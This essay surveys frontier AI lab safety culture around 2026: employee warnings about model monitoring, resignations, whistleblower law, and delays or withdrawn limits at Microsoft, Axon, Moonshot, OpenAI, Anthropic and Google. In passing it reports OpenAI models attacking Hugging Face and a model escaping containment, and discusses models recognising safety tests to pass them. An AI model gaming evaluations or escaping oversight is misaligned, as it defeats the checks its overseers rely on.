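Other nuclear methods would be harder to copy. Engineers understand reactors well enough to calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops, but Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse". Extra layers of protection also help less when they share a weakness. If three safety tests each independently miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if the model can recognise tests and behave well during them, it may pass all three, and the chance that they all miss it could stay close to 10%.

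### Emails about monitoring and a missed promise

Other complaints make Robinson's description of OpenAI's culture harder to dismiss. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) had reported four days earlier that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

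This is some of the best available evidence that a launch date has outweighed a safety concern at a frontier laboratory, because the reporters saw the messages and the executives gave their reason before anyone knew the test results. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Executives may also receive many warnings that come to nothing, but the risk of a model escaping is serious enough to need a fuller response than a reminder of the schedule.

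*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the report, includes OpenAI's response that it takes every concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some of its research. But the two employees had already reached the executives, so they didn't lack a way to raise their concerns.

Staff had apparently raised concerns about security much earlier, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people who spoke to reporters (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). In mid-September 2026, two weeks before the emails became public, Altman was still saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He may mean it, but the executives who answered those emails did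 not follow that principle.

Researchers who left OpenAI earlier had made similar complaints. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In January 2025, Steven Adler called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

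Leike's complaint is easier to check than most because OpenAI pledged a specific share of its computing power, 20%, to his team in 2023. The team was working on how to control AI much more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%.

### Resignations and disagreement in other laboratories

In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their reasons varied, so little can be inferred from the number of departures alone. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". He worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and his letter offers little basis for judging any particular decision at Anthropic.

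Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit this information. OpenAI had said that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Outsiders can at least test the first promise by comparing answers with and without advertisements.

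*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes a November Axios report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers and executives were divided over how fast to develop AI, and the researchers worried most about unreleased models that the companies were using internally. Some people wanted to pause training new models, while others were convinced that humans could stay in control of far more capable ones.

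Executives at both companies answer that AI could bring medical breakthroughs and faster science, and that China could overtake the United States if American companies held back. Delay does harm if the delayed model would have helped cure a disease. The argument about China is harder to assess, because companies in a race would make that argument whether or not slowing down was wise.

Some people in senior positions also urge caution. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI might destroy humanity within a decade, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said the company wouldn't speed up the training or deployment of its models until it was confident they were safe. People with this much authority have less reason to exaggerate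 than a frustrated junior employee does. But they also have more power to act, so it is fair to judge them by what their companies do.

### What protects or deters a person who speaks up

Laboratories pay staff partly in company shares, which employees usually earn over several years. An engineer might, for example, own shares worth $2 million and be due another $1 million if she stays for two more years. If she resigns, or her employer dismisses her for speaking up, she loses the $1 million. The shares she already owns may also lose value if investors believe her warning.

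According to 爱范儿, some readers of Robinson's essay joked that people in AI find their conscience once they are rich, and wanted anyone who resigns in protest to disclose their shares. Disclosure would be useful, but money also makes it easier to tell the truth, and a failed alarm is just as serious when a wealthy person reports it. Others suspected that the essay was publicity for a future sale of OpenAI's shares, though writing about failed safeguards would be an unlikely way to attract investors.

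Confidentiality agreements can be a stronger deterrent. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken anyone's shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. It still requires staff to protect confidential information, as most companies do.

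Evidence of danger may also be confidential, which makes it harder for staff to raise concerns. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. If the researchers leaked technical secrets, OpenAI had good reason to act, but its remaining staff may still become more nervous about sharing safety concerns.

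Whistleblower law helps in some of these cases. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

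The act could protect an engineer who reports that a model keeps escaping from its test environment. It probably wouldn't protect one who tells a newspaper that the company's culture is careless, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the press and the danger isn't specific. It also leaves out most harms from ordinary products. An engineer who reports that a repair assistant works poorly for non-native speakers would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

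The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. They can also protect staff who speak publicly if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, but many frontier researchers work in California. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company went public, because US law covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could matter if a company misled investors about its safeguards. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States, including contractors, and bar employers from removing that protection by contract.

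### How much a few voices can show

Robinson was close to the decisions he describes, though not equally close to all of them. Josh Marshall points out in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team turned what the engineers knew into documents that outsiders could understand. He is therefore a good witness on whether launches left enough time for safety work, but a weaker one on how soon AI could escape human control.

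Marshall also notes that Robinson was sceptical of catastrophic risks when he joined in 2023 and changed his mind while working there. This counts in his favour, because he didn't arrive looking for proof of what he already believed. But three years among people who take such risks seriously could have changed his views even without good evidence. Robinson hired a public relations firm, which probably helps explain why his essay got so much attention, though he says the decision to speak was his alone.

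The number of employees who object in public is a poor guide to how many agree with them. If ten of a laboratory's 5,000 employees speak out, there could be 50 worried employees (1% of staff), of whom one in five is willing to say so, or 1,000 (20%), of whom only one in 100 is. Employees who are content have little reason to say so publicly, and some who are worried stay quiet because of their shares or contracts.

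## Products and models that companies delayed, limited or withheld

Employees mostly speak out about launches that went ahead. Companies also hold products back but rarely talk about it, so the known cases are mainly ones that a company chose to announce or that a public dispute exposed. These cases probably overrepresent limits that made a company look good, compared with limits that lost it a customer without publicity.

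### Microsoft's emotion recognition

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that guessed people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Existing customers had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts don't agree on how to define emotions and that guesses that work for one group or region may fail for another. If an employer used the software on video interviews, for example, it could mark a nervous applicant as hostile. More training data might not fix this, because the applicant's face may not reveal the feeling.

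At the same time, Microsoft restricted facial recognition but kept selling it, requiring customers to apply for access and describe how they would use it. The company also kept some of the withdrawn functions in Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people, who may want to know whether a friend is smiling.

Microsoft decided to withdraw emotion recognition as part of its work to bring its face software into line with its Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to be a suitable solution to the problem it is meant to solve. A specialist who objects to a product can cite such a rule without having to show that the product will lose money. Microsoft didn't publish what the withdrawal cost, but emotion recognition was a small part of its cloud business, so the cost was probably modest.

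Amazon still offered similar emotion recognition software, so customers could switch. The limit became harder to avoid in February 2025, when an EU ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, took effect.

Eric Horvitz, who led Microsoft's research laboratories, said in 2018 that the company had cut off significant sales on the advice of its internal ethics committee. He didn't name the customers or give the amounts.

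### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon accepted its recommendation to keep facial recognition off body cameras.

In May 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. That month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed putting them in schools along with a network of cameras. Before the announcement, board members had pleaded with the company to pull back. Nine of the 12 resigned, and Smith paused the project within days of announcing it.

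The resignations and bad publicity achieved what the vote had not, but the members who resigned could not use that pressure again, and Axon lost the people who knew most about its plans. Axon has since loosened its earlier limit on body cameras. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate.

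Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of the company's board, has had the authority to delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. If it had, the company could publish the number of delays without revealing secrets about the models.

### A model that knows less about hacking

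Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, built a limit into the model itself. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still kept about five sixths of the improvement:

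(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 83%

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't monitor everyone who uses them or close a criminal's account. Leaving knowledge out of training is one of the few safeguards that remain in a model after people download it. Someone with suitable data could train the model further and restore some of the missing knowledge, but that takes expertise and money, so this safeguard would deter a casual attacker more than a government.

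The limit also hinders defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The commercial cost looks small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The safety benefit depends on the alternatives, because an attacker can choose a model whose developer left the material in.

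### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

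On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The pause was therefore narrower, and for the largest run longer, than the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests.

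OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of its reasons for the new safeguards. It told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* opens with that attack and the evidence about Astra, and says that the two added urgency to the work. Both accounts can be true if the work had already started, though the remark to reporters plays down the attack.

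Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. According to reports relayed by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), investors were disappointed at the time because OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's, and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter. The pause is therefore fairly good evidence that a company can keep to a safety threshold it set in advance, even when stopping is inconvenient.

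Sam Altman said the delay would affect later models, but he still expected to release a new one soon. The new monitoring may be a larger burden than the pause in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If the two shared a fixed supply of computing power, monitoring would take about a sixth of it.

Some readers quoted by Yicai suspected marketing, or wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain failed training runs. Outsiders can't easily check these suspicions, because OpenAI itself decided when Astra might have crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. A stronger rule would let an independent evaluator make at least one of those decisions.

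OpenAI paused training again in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 23 October, it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

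### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No failed test or accident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that he would extend it if necessary.

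Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

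The two views are compatible, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In this simplified example, the company's current AI makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the next model would make it 2.1 times as fast. Having the new model 42 days late then costs:

42 × (2.1 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 = 2 days of research

Postponing a new model by six weeks could lose Anthropic sales while barely slowing the arrival of more dangerous AI. If the postponed model were itself the first dangerous one, however, the postponement could delay dangerous AI by most of the six weeks. Even a gain of only two days overall may be worthwhile, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, and the company can use the time to secure its systems.

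Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland estimates that these repeated waits would together delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits delay progress by less than their combined length because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

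Critics who want a full stop were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days he revised this to 85 km/h. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, citing AI's benefits and competition from authoritarian states.

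It is also hard to check what Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Planning documents from before the decision could settle this by showing when Anthropic had meant to start the next round and how much computing power it had set aside.

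Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will punish any slowdown, though one day's trading in a newly listed company can't show that investors liked the delay.

Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This might work for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for others to copy.

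### Promises that companies took back

In June 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, in which its AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. A few months later, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said this was partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and partly because it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required.

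In February 2025, Google deleted both promises. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, which leaves the company to judge each project.

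Human Rights Watch said Google's removal of its ban on weapons work showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Google's stated wish to support national security doesn't explain why it needed to remove the ban, because the 2018 principles had always allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

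In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

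Kaplan's argument is a serious one, close to that of the race model, in which a careful team that falls behind lets a less careful one win. But the original promise was useful mainly because it would apply when competition made stopping painful. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he welcomed the greater openness but feared that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

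Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own initiative, in line with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for a slowdown. A company can evidently be cautious without a strict promise. But a published rule lets governments and rivals plan ahead, which is harder when the company has yet to decide what it will do.

The week it loosened its policy, Anthropic refused to drop two other limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department had wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Perhaps Anthropic could keep these limits because they endangered some government business, whereas a promise to stop training could have endangered the whole company. Amodei says that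 Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

### Power, rivals and cost

| Case | Who could stop the work | What rivals did | Visible cost of the limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's emotion recognition | Managers applying an internal standard | Amazon kept selling similar software | No figure published | Still in place |
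| Axon's Taser drone | Chief executive, after his advisers resigned | Little direct competition | No sales yet to lose | A pause, not a permanent ban |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Other open models remained available | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Others can partly undo it |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's leaders, under a written threshold | Anthropic delayed a run in November | Later releases and computing power | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |
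| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's leaders | OpenAI had already paused twice | At least six weeks | Until January at the earliest |
| Google's weapons pledge | Google's leaders | Several took on military work | Part of the reason for leaving a bid worth up to $10 billion | Under seven years |
| Anthropic's promise to stop training | Anthropic's leaders | Wrote their own policies and kept racing | No known halt | About two and a half years |

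In none of these cases did an ethics specialist or an outside board have the final say. The leaders who set a limit could usually remove it, so whether it lasted depended largely on what they stood to lose by removing it. A written threshold makes a limit harder to remove, because the company has to explain in public why the threshold no longer applies. The landlords' repair company could write one too, for example by stating in its contracts that it won't launch the assistant while it misses more than 10% of urgent calls from any accent group. Customers would then know before signing that the launch might be delayed.

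Companies seem to find limits easier to keep when they cost little money. Microsoft gave up a minor feature, whereas Google's pledge kept it out of a growing market that its rivals had entered. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and small companies sometimes accept large losses, as the startups that turned down business did. Some expensive limits may also have lasted for years unreported, since broken promises get more coverage than kept ones.

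Competitors sometimes restrict a product at about the same time without an agreement. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it was leaving the market for general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year, and the day after that, Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely. Each company had less reason to fear losing customers once the others had stopped, and the public was angry at all of them at the same time.

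Frontier laboratories have had no comparable moment, and many of their staff don't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement doesn't commit the signatories' employers to slow down in the meantime.
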